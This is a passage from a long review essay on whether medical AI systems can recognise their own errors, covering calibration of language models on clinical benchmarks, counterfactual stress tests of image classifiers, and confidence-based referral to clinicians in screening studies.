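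In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) simulate more specific changes. They train a generative model on images labelled with the scanner and the patient's sex. The generative model can then redraw a radiograph as if another scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. A developer can test a diagnostic model on these redrawn images without collecting diagnoses for patients imaged on the other scanner.

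The team trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one make of scanner, then compared how they performed on redrawn images and on real images from another make. The table shows the correlation between the simulated and real changes in performance. The mammography models estimated breast density.

| Change | Redrawn images | Best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest radiographs | 0.93 | 0.30 |
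| Recorded sex, chest radiographs | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Both, chest radiographs | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | Lower than 0.69 |

The high correlation of 0.93 is good evidence that redrawn images can predict whether a change of scanner will help or harm, but weak evidence that they can predict which of several similar classifiers will lose the most performance. It covers 18 classifiers, nine for each direction of the scanner change. Performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, and the redrawn images reproduced this. Of the 153 possible pairs of classifiers, 81 combine one from each direction. If the method ordered all of those pairs correctly and the other 72 at random, its rank correlation (Kendall's τ) would be about 0.53, slightly higher than the actual figure of 0.49.

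Someone also has to name the attribute to change, and the generative model has to be trained on images that show it. Stammel and colleagues included images from the target scanners in the training data, but not their diagnoses. They present the method as a test for specific changes, not as a forecast for any new hospital.

### Categories from a large pretrained model

A network trained on millions of images and texts might supply the missing categories. *LADDER* (2024) uses language models to suggest the attributes behind a classifier's errors, so nobody has to write a list of categories for that classifier. It improved the precision of slice discovery on medical images by 50% over earlier methods.

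The categories still come from outside the audited model. When Eyuboglu and colleagues changed only Domino's embedding, the audited classifiers' own features did almost 15 percentage points worse on everyday photographs than embeddings from two large pretrained networks. The gap was much smaller when the weakness was a shortcut, probably because a classifier that relies on a chest drain has to represent the drain. Outside knowledge helps more with a rare subtype that the classifier never learned to distinguish.

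Using a large pretrained network to form the clusters does not always improve them. When Sohoni and colleagues did this with GEORGE, its accuracy for blond men rose from 52.4% to 86.0%, matching a model trained with the true subgroups. The same change made the results on the bird photographs worse.

For chest radiographs, Domino learned its embeddings and took its descriptions from radiologists' reports. Such a method is likely to do well on things radiologists write about, such as tubes, fractures and fluid. It is more likely to miss a disease too new to appear in the reports, or a technical fault that they don't mention. Software might have correctly grouped the images from the photoacoustic machine with broken sensors, but a list of phrases from clinical reports would probably not have included one that explained what the images had in common.

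## Do language models know when their medical answers are wrong?

Recent language models tend to give higher confidence for their right medical answers than for their wrong ones. But they also fail on whole types of question while their stated confidence is high, most clearly on questions that nobody could answer. Warning a model that such questions may occur helps a great deal, but the person writing the warning has to anticipate them.

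A language model might seem better able than an image classifier to detect its own mistakes, because its training text may include descriptions of rare diseases, unusual patients and common diagnostic errors. A chest X-ray classifier learns only from its training images and their labels.

### Three measures of confidence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token and picks one, often partly at random. Researchers can measure the model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens it picked, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. They can also prompt the model to give its confidence as a number, which is called stated confidence.

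Suppose a model answers the same question about a patient ten times, writing "pneumonia" seven times, "bacterial pneumonia" twice and "heart failure" once. The exact words "bacterial pneumonia" have a probability of only about 20%, although nine of the ten answers name a pneumonia. If a user then asks for a confidence level, the model might write 70%, 90% or 99%, since this number need not match either the probability of the exact words or the share of answers that agree in meaning.

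In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared these measures on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 clinical specialties, using ten open models. To measure agreement, they generated ten answers per question, grouped them by the option chosen and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is lower when the answers agree more. Agreement was the best measure overall and worked well even for the smallest model. Token probabilities were mostly poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, and mostly poorly calibrated. Stated confidence was more reliable in larger models. The models, mostly versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, are now old.

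### Is there an internal signal?

A model might compute its stated confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might already have formed an estimate while answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested this by adding a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the network's internal numbers. Adding the pattern right after the answer, before the model had stated any confidence, raised or lowered the confidence it later wrote to match. Adding it at the first token of the answer had no effect. This suggests that the network forms an estimate as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later. The study also found that stated confidence reflects more than the token probabilities.

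A language model's confidence does not necessarily indicate whether its answer is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a network's internal numbers just before its answer to predict whether the answer would be right, and achieved an AUROC of 0.59 at best, where 0.5 is chance. The model used its confidence to decide when to decline a question, but the study found no sign that it had any other information about whether it was right.

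In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to train ten small open models to predict their own accuracy better. They defined a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question as the probability it gave to the correct option, and trained a copy of each model to predict this number before answering. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

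They also examined what the trained models had learned to predict. One candidate was consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one option, whether or not that option is right. They define it as

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities over the options and *M* is the number of options. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the first option is correct and 0.01 if another one is.

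On arithmetic questions, which closely resembled those in training, one trained model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical questions from specialties left out of training, such as ophthalmology, the confidence of a model of the same kind had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency (how often it gave the same answer) and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Across all the models and datasets, confidence tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training questions and consistency on less similar ones.

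Yax and colleagues think that a model's consistent errors may be undetectable from its internal signals, because a false belief and a true one can produce the same signal. Similarly, in the earlier example of two hospitals, it was impossible to tell from the training data which feature was the reliable sign of disease. The models in this experiment were small and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that training on familiar specialties does not teach a model to recognise its errors in a new one.

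### Questions with no right answer

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify questions they cannot answer. Its benchmark, MetaMedQA, has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, mostly in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each has four ordinary options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer".

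An ordinary option is correct for 1,096 of the questions. Another 115 have had their right answer removed, so "None of the above" is correct. The remaining 162 cannot be answered, so the correct choice is "I don't know". Of those 162, some are malformed, for example because they refer to a missing image, and 100 concern the Glianorex, an imaginary organ that Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues had invented in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* to separate reasoning from memorised knowledge.

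Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, all of which are now old. They measured how often each model recognised that the correct answer was missing from the options or that a question was unanswerable, and whether its confidence matched its accuracy. Every model had serious weaknesses, and the models gave confident answers even when the correct option was absent. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for only six of the 162 unanswerable questions (3.7%).

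When the prompt warned GPT-4o that some questions might be unanswerable, its unknown recall (the share of unanswerable questions it identified) rose to between 44.4% and 51.8%, depending on the wording. The warning added no medical knowledge, so the model must already have been able to recognise many of these questions but did not check for them unprompted. This is good evidence that specifying categories beforehand matters, although the model still missed about half of the unanswerable questions. A warning may also make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly, so a hospital would need to measure both effects.

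A general instruction to be careful may not work as well. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions on topics such as fairness, privacy and resistance to misleading prompts. Researchers tested 16 language models on it and found that adding instructions that emphasised safe behaviour brought only limited and inconsistent improvements. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the MetaMedQA warning probably worked because it described the problem to look for.

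*Could you be wrong* (2025) objects that choosing an ordinary option does not prove a lack of self-knowledge. In its example, ChatGPT answered a question about the Glianorex. When asked "could you be wrong?", it replied that the organ was fictional and listed other reasons for doubt. The objection is fair, since the relevant knowledge was available and the exam format may have kept the model from using it. But a doctor would have to ask the follow-up question after every answer, and asking would help only if the model expressed more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones, which one example can't establish.

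### One ability or several?

Two studies from 2026 repeated the test with newer models. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, published in May, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano. In September, *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and TypeSafe AI's Jev without giving either model a warning. Jev assigns probabilities to options the user supplies and writes no text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

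| Model | All questions | Answer missing | Unknowable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.4 | 19.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 67.8 | 56.2 |
| Jev | 74.8 | 53.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7 | 73.9 | 8.6 |

GPT-6 Sol was the best of the four models at detecting missing answers but the worst at detecting unknowable questions. Even GPT-4.1 nano did three times as well on the unknowable questions. When asked about the fictional organ, Jev chose an ordinary answer 52 times out of 100 and "None of the above" 38 times.

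According to the May study, separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence, recognising a missing answer and recognising an unknowable question are distinct abilities, and a model can be better at one than another. The later results fit this view. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol were about equally good at separating right from wrong answers by confidence (AUROC 0.819 and 0.801), but their unknown recall differed by nearly 50 percentage points.

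However, the two studies used different prompts, which could explain much of that difference. The May study had the models state for each question whether they needed more information, which may have acted as a mild warning. Testing both models with both prompts would show how much the prompts matter. One extra sentence raised GPT-4o's unknown recall more than tenfold, so low recall may partly reflect a habit of answering rather than a lack of ability.

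*Medmarks* (2026), a large collection of medical benchmarks, scores models on MetaMedQA only by overall accuracy, which does not show these differences. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol are only about two points apart by that measure.

Better calibration did not make a model's confidence more useful for choosing which answers to accept. Jev, the better calibrated model, gave a probability of 90% or more to only 48 of its 346 wrong answers, while GPT-6 Sol did so for 180 of its 237. But when Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept roughly the most confident half of each model's answers, about 94% were right for both models. GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were too high, but they still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it made fewer errors overall.

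### Exam questions by specialty

Older models' stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 questions from five specialties. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 5.4 percentage points, and one small model stated higher confidence when it was wrong. Less accurate models tended to state higher confidence.

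Later models did better. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they prompted the model again to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
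| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Newer models have replaced all six. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the second-worst calibration, so a hospital could not have judged its calibration from its accuracy.

Calibration also varied by specialty. Averaged over the models, the calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that skin disease may be better represented in training data, or that preventive medicine may have more debatable answers. They did not control for question difficulty.

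The threefold difference is probably somewhat exaggerated. Even a perfectly calibrated model that always states 90% confidence would show an average calibration error of about 0.024 on 100 questions by chance, and comparing the best and worst of 20 specialties selects the most extreme results. A calibration error of 0.10 can also come from too little confidence, as when a model states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Boie and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that an error of 0.10 means confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten.

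Testoni and Calixto found even larger differences in accuracy. One version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 93% of the clinical psychology questions correctly but only 31% of those on speech-language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. All ten models did about as badly on that specialty, perhaps partly because the questions were poor. Agreement between answers also predicted correctness better or worse depending on the specialty and the type of question, such as diagnosis or treatment.

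These comparisons were possible because every question had a specialty label. Averages by specialty would probably not show a model's overconfidence about patients with two particular diseases at once.

### Altered and unusual questions

A high exam score may depend on familiar patterns in the questions. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the right answer to exam questions with "None of the other answers". According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, the researchers altered 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was the only correct one.

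Every model scored lower on these questions than on the originals. The drop ranged from 8.8 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 (six of the 68 questions) to 38.2 points for Llama 3.3 (26 questions). OpenAI's o3-mini dropped 16.2 points and GPT-4o dropped 36.8. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops.

Those models are old too, but the weakness persists. On MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the questions right when an ordinary option was correct and 73.9% when the right answer was missing from the options. The two groups contain different questions, so the difference is only a rough measure of the effect.

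*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which often suggests bleeding in the brain, but who has no brain. Others give a test result near a familiar cutoff and add a fact that means the cutoff doesn't apply. About half the questions include an option to seek more information.

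On Kim and colleagues' questions, five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and used the agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. For the best models, agreement was higher than accuracy. Agreement was the best measure of confidence in Testoni and Calixto's comparison, but it cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time.

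The questions were meant to mislead language models, so these scores do not estimate accuracy on ordinary patients, and the models tested are now old. GPT-6 Sol has since scored 82.4% on DiagnosisArena, a set of 915 diagnostic cases from medical journals that leaves out cases earlier models solved easily. It stated at least 90% confidence in 71.1% of the cases, and 91.1% of those answers were right, compared with 82.4% overall, so its stated confidence was useful.

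A more accurate model does not necessarily give more reliable confidence ratings. Ahmad (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, wrote 45 imaginary cases in which a model had to decide between Alzheimer-type disease and memory problems caused by depression. The strength of the evidence varied, and some cases had conflicting or missing information. An exploratory comparison of GPT models suggested that newer or stronger ones were not always better at giving higher confidence to right answers. The study had few cases, all of one kind, so this is weaker evidence than the large improvement from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.5 on MetaMedQA.

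### Guessing and what training rewards

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question can guess or decline, and training can change which it does without changing its knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures how often models answer wrongly instead of declining, using factual questions from several fields. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either answers wrongly or declines.

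When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, it found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, rates differed widely between leading models. The firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October 2026, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first answers 59% of the other 400 incorrectly, giving 236 wrong answers, and declines the remaining 164. The second answers only 4% of the 400 incorrectly, giving 16 wrong answers, and declines 384. When a user gets an answer, it is therefore right 72% of the time from the first model and 97% of the time from the second, even though both gave the same number of correct answers.

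A low rate does not always mean that a model can tell when it would be wrong, because a model can also achieve one by declining nearly every question. Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that could tell would decline the questions it would get wrong and still answer those it would get right.

Developers can influence this through the way they score answers in training. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns none and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, so it pays to answer only if

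*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a wild guess is worthwhile. Yax and colleagues point out that training and tests often reward models for always producing an answer, and most medical exam benchmarks count a declined question as wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. The penalty would have to be nine points to make it decline whenever its confidence is below 90%.

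However, the model's decision to answer depends on its own estimate of *p*. If it assigns a 95% probability to a wrong diagnosis for every patient in some category, it will still answer under the strictest of these rules. A penalty can discourage low-confidence guesses, but it can't reveal errors made with high confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's high rate therefore suggests that training could improve the model, while Gemini 4 Argon's low rate on general facts does not show that it would detect a systematic failure in diagnosis.

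### Are people any better?

People are often overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence with that of chatbots on several tasks. Three of the tasks were predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners and guessing what rough sketches showed. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

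| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football results | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Oscar winners | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The chatbots did about as well as people, and ChatGPT did clearly better on the Oscars. But the chatbots' estimates of their own scores did not improve with experience as people's did. Before the sketch task, people predicted that they would get 13.1 of 20 sketches right. Afterwards they estimated 12.9, and they had actually averaged 12.4. Gemini predicted 10.0, averaged only 0.9, and then estimated 14.4. ChatGPT's estimate also became less accurate after the task.

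Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, found that GPT-4's confidence hardly changed with the difficulty of the questions, whereas people's confidence followed it closely. They asked 87 people 60 general knowledge questions about Japan and gave GPT-4 the same questions 87 times. On questions without answer options, people were right 52% of the time and stated 56% confidence on average, while GPT-4 was right 78% of the time and stated 93%. With two options, people were right 73% of the time and stated 72% confidence. GPT-4 was more accurate than people throughout.

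Neither study involved medicine, and both used models that are now old. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports on a comparison of language models and doctors using script concordance tests, which examine how people revise a judgement about a patient when they receive new information. The models often did worse than senior residents because of overconfidence. Human doctors are not a perfect standard, but they may be better at noticing when new evidence should change their minds.

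### From exam questions to an unfamiliar kind of patient

GPT-6 Sol's results on MetaMedQA show that good calibration on ordinary questions is weak evidence of good calibration on an untested category. The counts below are calculated from Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's percentages.

| Kind of question | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary option correct | 1,096 | 1,037 | 59 |
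| Answer missing | 115 | 85 | 30 |
| Unknowable | 162 | 14 | 148 |
| All | 1,373 | 1,136 | 237 |

Unknowable questions made up 12% of the test and produced 62% of the errors. This failure was systematic, and the stated probabilities usually gave no warning of it. Of the 237 wrong answers, 180 had a stated probability of at least 90%. Only 89 errors were on the other two kinds of question, so at least 91 of the 148 errors on unknowable questions must have had a stated probability that high.

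A test with only ordinary questions would have found GPT-6 Sol slightly overconfident. Its average stated probability over the whole test was 97.3%. Even if it had stated 100% on every question without a correct ordinary option, its average on the ordinary ones would have been 96.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 94.6%, so its confidence was between 2 and about 5 points too high, which most hospitals would probably consider acceptable. On the other 277 questions, its average confidence was at least 86% and its accuracy was 36%.

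The ordinary questions would not have revealed this gap. A similar problem arises in a clinic when a patient's record lacks the test result needed to tell two diseases apart. A model whose exam questions always contained enough information may name one of the diseases with high confidence.

The models similarly failed to recognise most cases of inconclusive evidence. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave them 500 research questions with the abstracts of the relevant studies, and asked whether the answer was yes, no or maybe. GPT-6 Sol answered 78.2% of the questions correctly, but it answered "maybe" in only 14 of the 55 cases where that was correct. Jev did so in 15.

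The MedGuard researchers gave the models cases that differed only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, and asked them to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. They counted a prediction as fair if it stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means complete consistency, the average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. Some changes may be justified, since the risk of death can differ between men and women with the same disease. But UVA Research News also reports that models sometimes gave different weight to the same medical history depending on the patient's background. Comparing such cases can reveal an inconsistency even when nobody knows the right prediction, but someone has to choose which characteristic to change.

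## What happens when patients are referred according to the model's confidence?

Referring the cases where the model is least confident to a clinician usually makes the model more accurate on the rest. The remaining errors are those the model makes with high confidence, and they can be concentrated in one category of patient, whom no clinician then examines. A clinician who does examine such a patient may still miss the error, because clinicians tend to move towards a model's answer whether it is right or wrong.

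### The arithmetic of referral

In the usual design, called selective prediction, the model decides a case alone if its confidence is above a set level, and a clinician decides the rest. Suppose a model is wrong on 500 of a hospital's 10,000 cases. The hospital refers the 2,000 cases where the model's confidence is lowest, which include 300 of the errors, and clinicians correct all 300. Suppose also that the other 200 errors all fall in one category of 400 patients, and the model's confidence is high for all 400.

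| | Cases | Model's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Referred to clinicians | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| Decided by the model | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% |
| – in the category | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| – all others | 7,600 | 0 | 0% |

By the usual measures, the confidence score works well. The model is wrong three times as often on the referred cases as on the average case, and its error rate on the rest is half the rate for all cases. But half of the patients in the category get a wrong diagnosis without review, the same number as before. Referring 5,000 cases instead of 2,000 would not help these patients if their confidence scores are among the highest.

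This is the worst case. If the 200 errors were scattered at random, a hospital might accept the 2.5% error rate.

### Groups that gain less, or lose

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied what happens between these extremes in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They give each prediction a margin, which equals the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. If the model keeps only cases with a confidence of at least τ, its accuracy on them is

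(1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)),

where F(τ) is the share of margins below τ. The table applies this formula to three imaginary groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy at confidence 1 or more | Share of cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

Referral helps the second group, but less than the first, so the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points. In the third group, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right, so referring the least confident cases removes a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, referral raises a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more and lowers it otherwise.

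They then tested five real datasets, including one of 156,848 chest radiographs. The model for detecting pleural effusion in these radiographs did worst on patients who had an effusion but no chest tube or other device, much like the model that missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. As the effusion model kept fewer cases, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy on this group rose slightly and then fell. In a task on sentence pairs, keeping only the half of cases the model was most confident about raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

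Some widening might be unavoidable, so the team compared each result with a hypothetical referral system that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real one but picks them without regard to group. The worst group did substantially worse under real referral than under the hypothetical system.

Training the models to minimise the worst group's error, as GEORGE did with its clusters, largely solved the problem, and referral then improved accuracy in every group. But the groups here came from labels on every training case, so someone had to recognise beforehand that chest tubes might matter.

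### Endoscopy images of a different resolution

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested referral on a model that failed on unfamiliar images. They trained an ensemble of five networks to distinguish abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract. When the training and test images came from the same mix, the AUROC was 0.994 and the sensitivity was 0.945. They then trained on the 837 images with the most common resolution and tested on 5,909 images with other resolutions. The AUROC fell to 0.723 and the sensitivity to 0.417, though the smaller training set probably contributed.

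Referring all but the most confident quarter of the images to clinicians raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 0.646 to 0.798 on the images the model kept. This left the model with 1,477 images and clinicians with 4,432, so it would not save much work.

The confidence scores also revealed a category the model handled poorly, which nobody had to specify in advance. The model made many of its errors on ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel that can be subtle in its milder grades. Its average uncertainty was 0.54 for the mildest grade, compared with 0.32 for polyps and 0.08 for severe inflammation of the gullet, so referral by confidence would have sent clinicians a large share of the colitis images.

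The figures reported by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues do not support their conclusion that referral reliably picks out normal cases that the model can handle alone. Accuracy on the 1,477 images was 85.2%, sensitivity 61.1% and specificity 98.5%. This is possible only if about 525 of the images were abnormal, so the model's results must have been roughly as follows.

| Model's confident answer | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
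|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 938 | 204 | 18% |
| Abnormal | 321 | 14 | 4% |

A clinician could have trusted only the model's confident "abnormal" answers. A screening programme has far fewer abnormal images, so a smaller share of the model's confident "normal" answers would be wrong there. But if its sensitivity stayed the same, the model would still miss about two in five of the abnormal images it kept rather than referred.

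### When referral made the ranking worse

In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (2023), Srivastava, Patel and colleagues trained models to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in American photographs of the retina, then tested them on Indian photographs. Referral worked as intended on American images. On Indian images, one network had an AUROC of 0.94 with no referral, 0.91 on the half of cases with the highest confidence, and 0.82 on the 30% with the highest confidence.

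The cause was a group of healthy eyes that the model confidently labelled as diseased. Accuracy can hide such a problem. Suppose a model clears 80 of 100 healthy people and flags 90 of 100 people with the disease, an accuracy of 85%. The hospital lets it decide the 80 most confident cases and refers the rest. Of those 80, 60 are correct flags, 12 are healthy people correctly cleared and 8 are false flags. Accuracy rises to 90%, but specificity falls from 80% to 60%. In the real data, accuracy also rose slightly, from 0.86 without referral to an average of 0.90 over all referral rates.

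*Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach* found the same pattern in 2022. For every method it tested on the Indian images, the AUROC fell as the model kept fewer cases. Both papers used the same two image collections, so their results don't show whether the pattern holds in other countries.

Srivastava and colleagues found two fixes that worked, split referral and adversarial training. Split referral ranks positive and negative predictions separately and refers the same share of each. Adversarial training uses unlabelled images from the new site and penalises the network for relying on features that reveal which site an image came from. The table gives the AUROC of a second network, averaged over all referral rates. It includes a test on chest radiographs, with training images from Stanford and test images from the NIH.

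| Method | Retinopathy | Chest radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary referral | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.870 | 0.827 |
| Split referral | 0.964 | 0.880 |
| Adversarial training | 0.979 | 0.882 |

Changing the rule for choosing cases made a difference, while using a better uncertainty score (dropout) hardly did. The team also proves that accuracy rises steadily under split referral as long as patients with higher predicted probabilities have the disease more often at the new site. That condition is reasonable but not guaranteed. It fails in world B of the earlier example with two hospitals and two features, where answers the model gave with 94% confidence were right less often than those it gave with 65% confidence.

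Both repairs rely on a division already present in the data, either the predicted diagnosis or the site, so neither can directly protect patients in a category that nobody has recorded.

### Referral in breast screening

Most of the evidence from real clinics comes from breast screening. The results are good on average, but radiologists still read every mammogram in the largest studies.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software, made by a company that took part in the study, tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, the software raised an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists chose for each examination whether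 to use the software. After adjustment for differences between the groups, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled a similar proportion of women in each group for further tests.

The alerts are good evidence that showing clinicians a model's confidence can help. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts on examinations they had just called normal and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

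The "normal" tags may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists using the system found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where nobody saw the tags, they found 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, radiologists using the system would have found about 36. They also spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination, compared with 67 seconds on an untagged one. Perhaps the tag made them less watchful, but the numbers of cancers are small, and the two groups of examinations differed because radiologists chose when to use the system. Even if the tags did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts helped them find many more.

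A Spanish trial went further and let the software clear low-risk examinations by itself. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared this strategy with standard double reading on images from the same 31,301 women. The strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also recalled 14.8% more women, an increase too large to meet the trial's limit.

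Detection rates leave out cancers that everyone missed, so a Swedish trial counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a system in which software determined whether one or two radiologists read the images (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The software therefore did not lead to more missed cancers overall, though a radiologist still saw every image.

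These averages could hide a category that did worse. The German team checked by age, breast density and whether the woman had attended before, and found detection 12% to 23% higher in every group. The sites used machines from five makers, but the team did not report the same comparison by make, which mattered in the Swiss study.

A Dutch study used a separate measure of the model's uncertainty as well as its cancer score. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the model would have decided 38% of examinations alone, with practically the same detection and recall rates as double reading. Its AUROC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was not. Among the test examinations, the model would have confidently cleared only one woman whose cancer radiologists had found at screening, so a hidden category of such misses is unlikely. But this was a simulation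 on old images, and the researchers set the thresholds using data from women at the same screening unit.

Those thresholds may not carry over to other hospitals. Fransen, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, tested referral on 1,612 prostate MRI scans from three hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The best cutoff for uncertainty was 0.094 at one hospital and 0.037 at another. When the allowed loss of specificity was 10 points, the model could handle more than 20% of the scans at one hospital and 10% at a second, but the benefit at the third was not statistically significant. When the limit was 5 points, the benefit was not significant at any of the three.

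### Do clinicians catch a confident error?

A hospital could have a clinician review the confident cases too. This protects patients only if the clinician can disagree with the model when it is wrong.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest radiographs, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant saw two cases without a model, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

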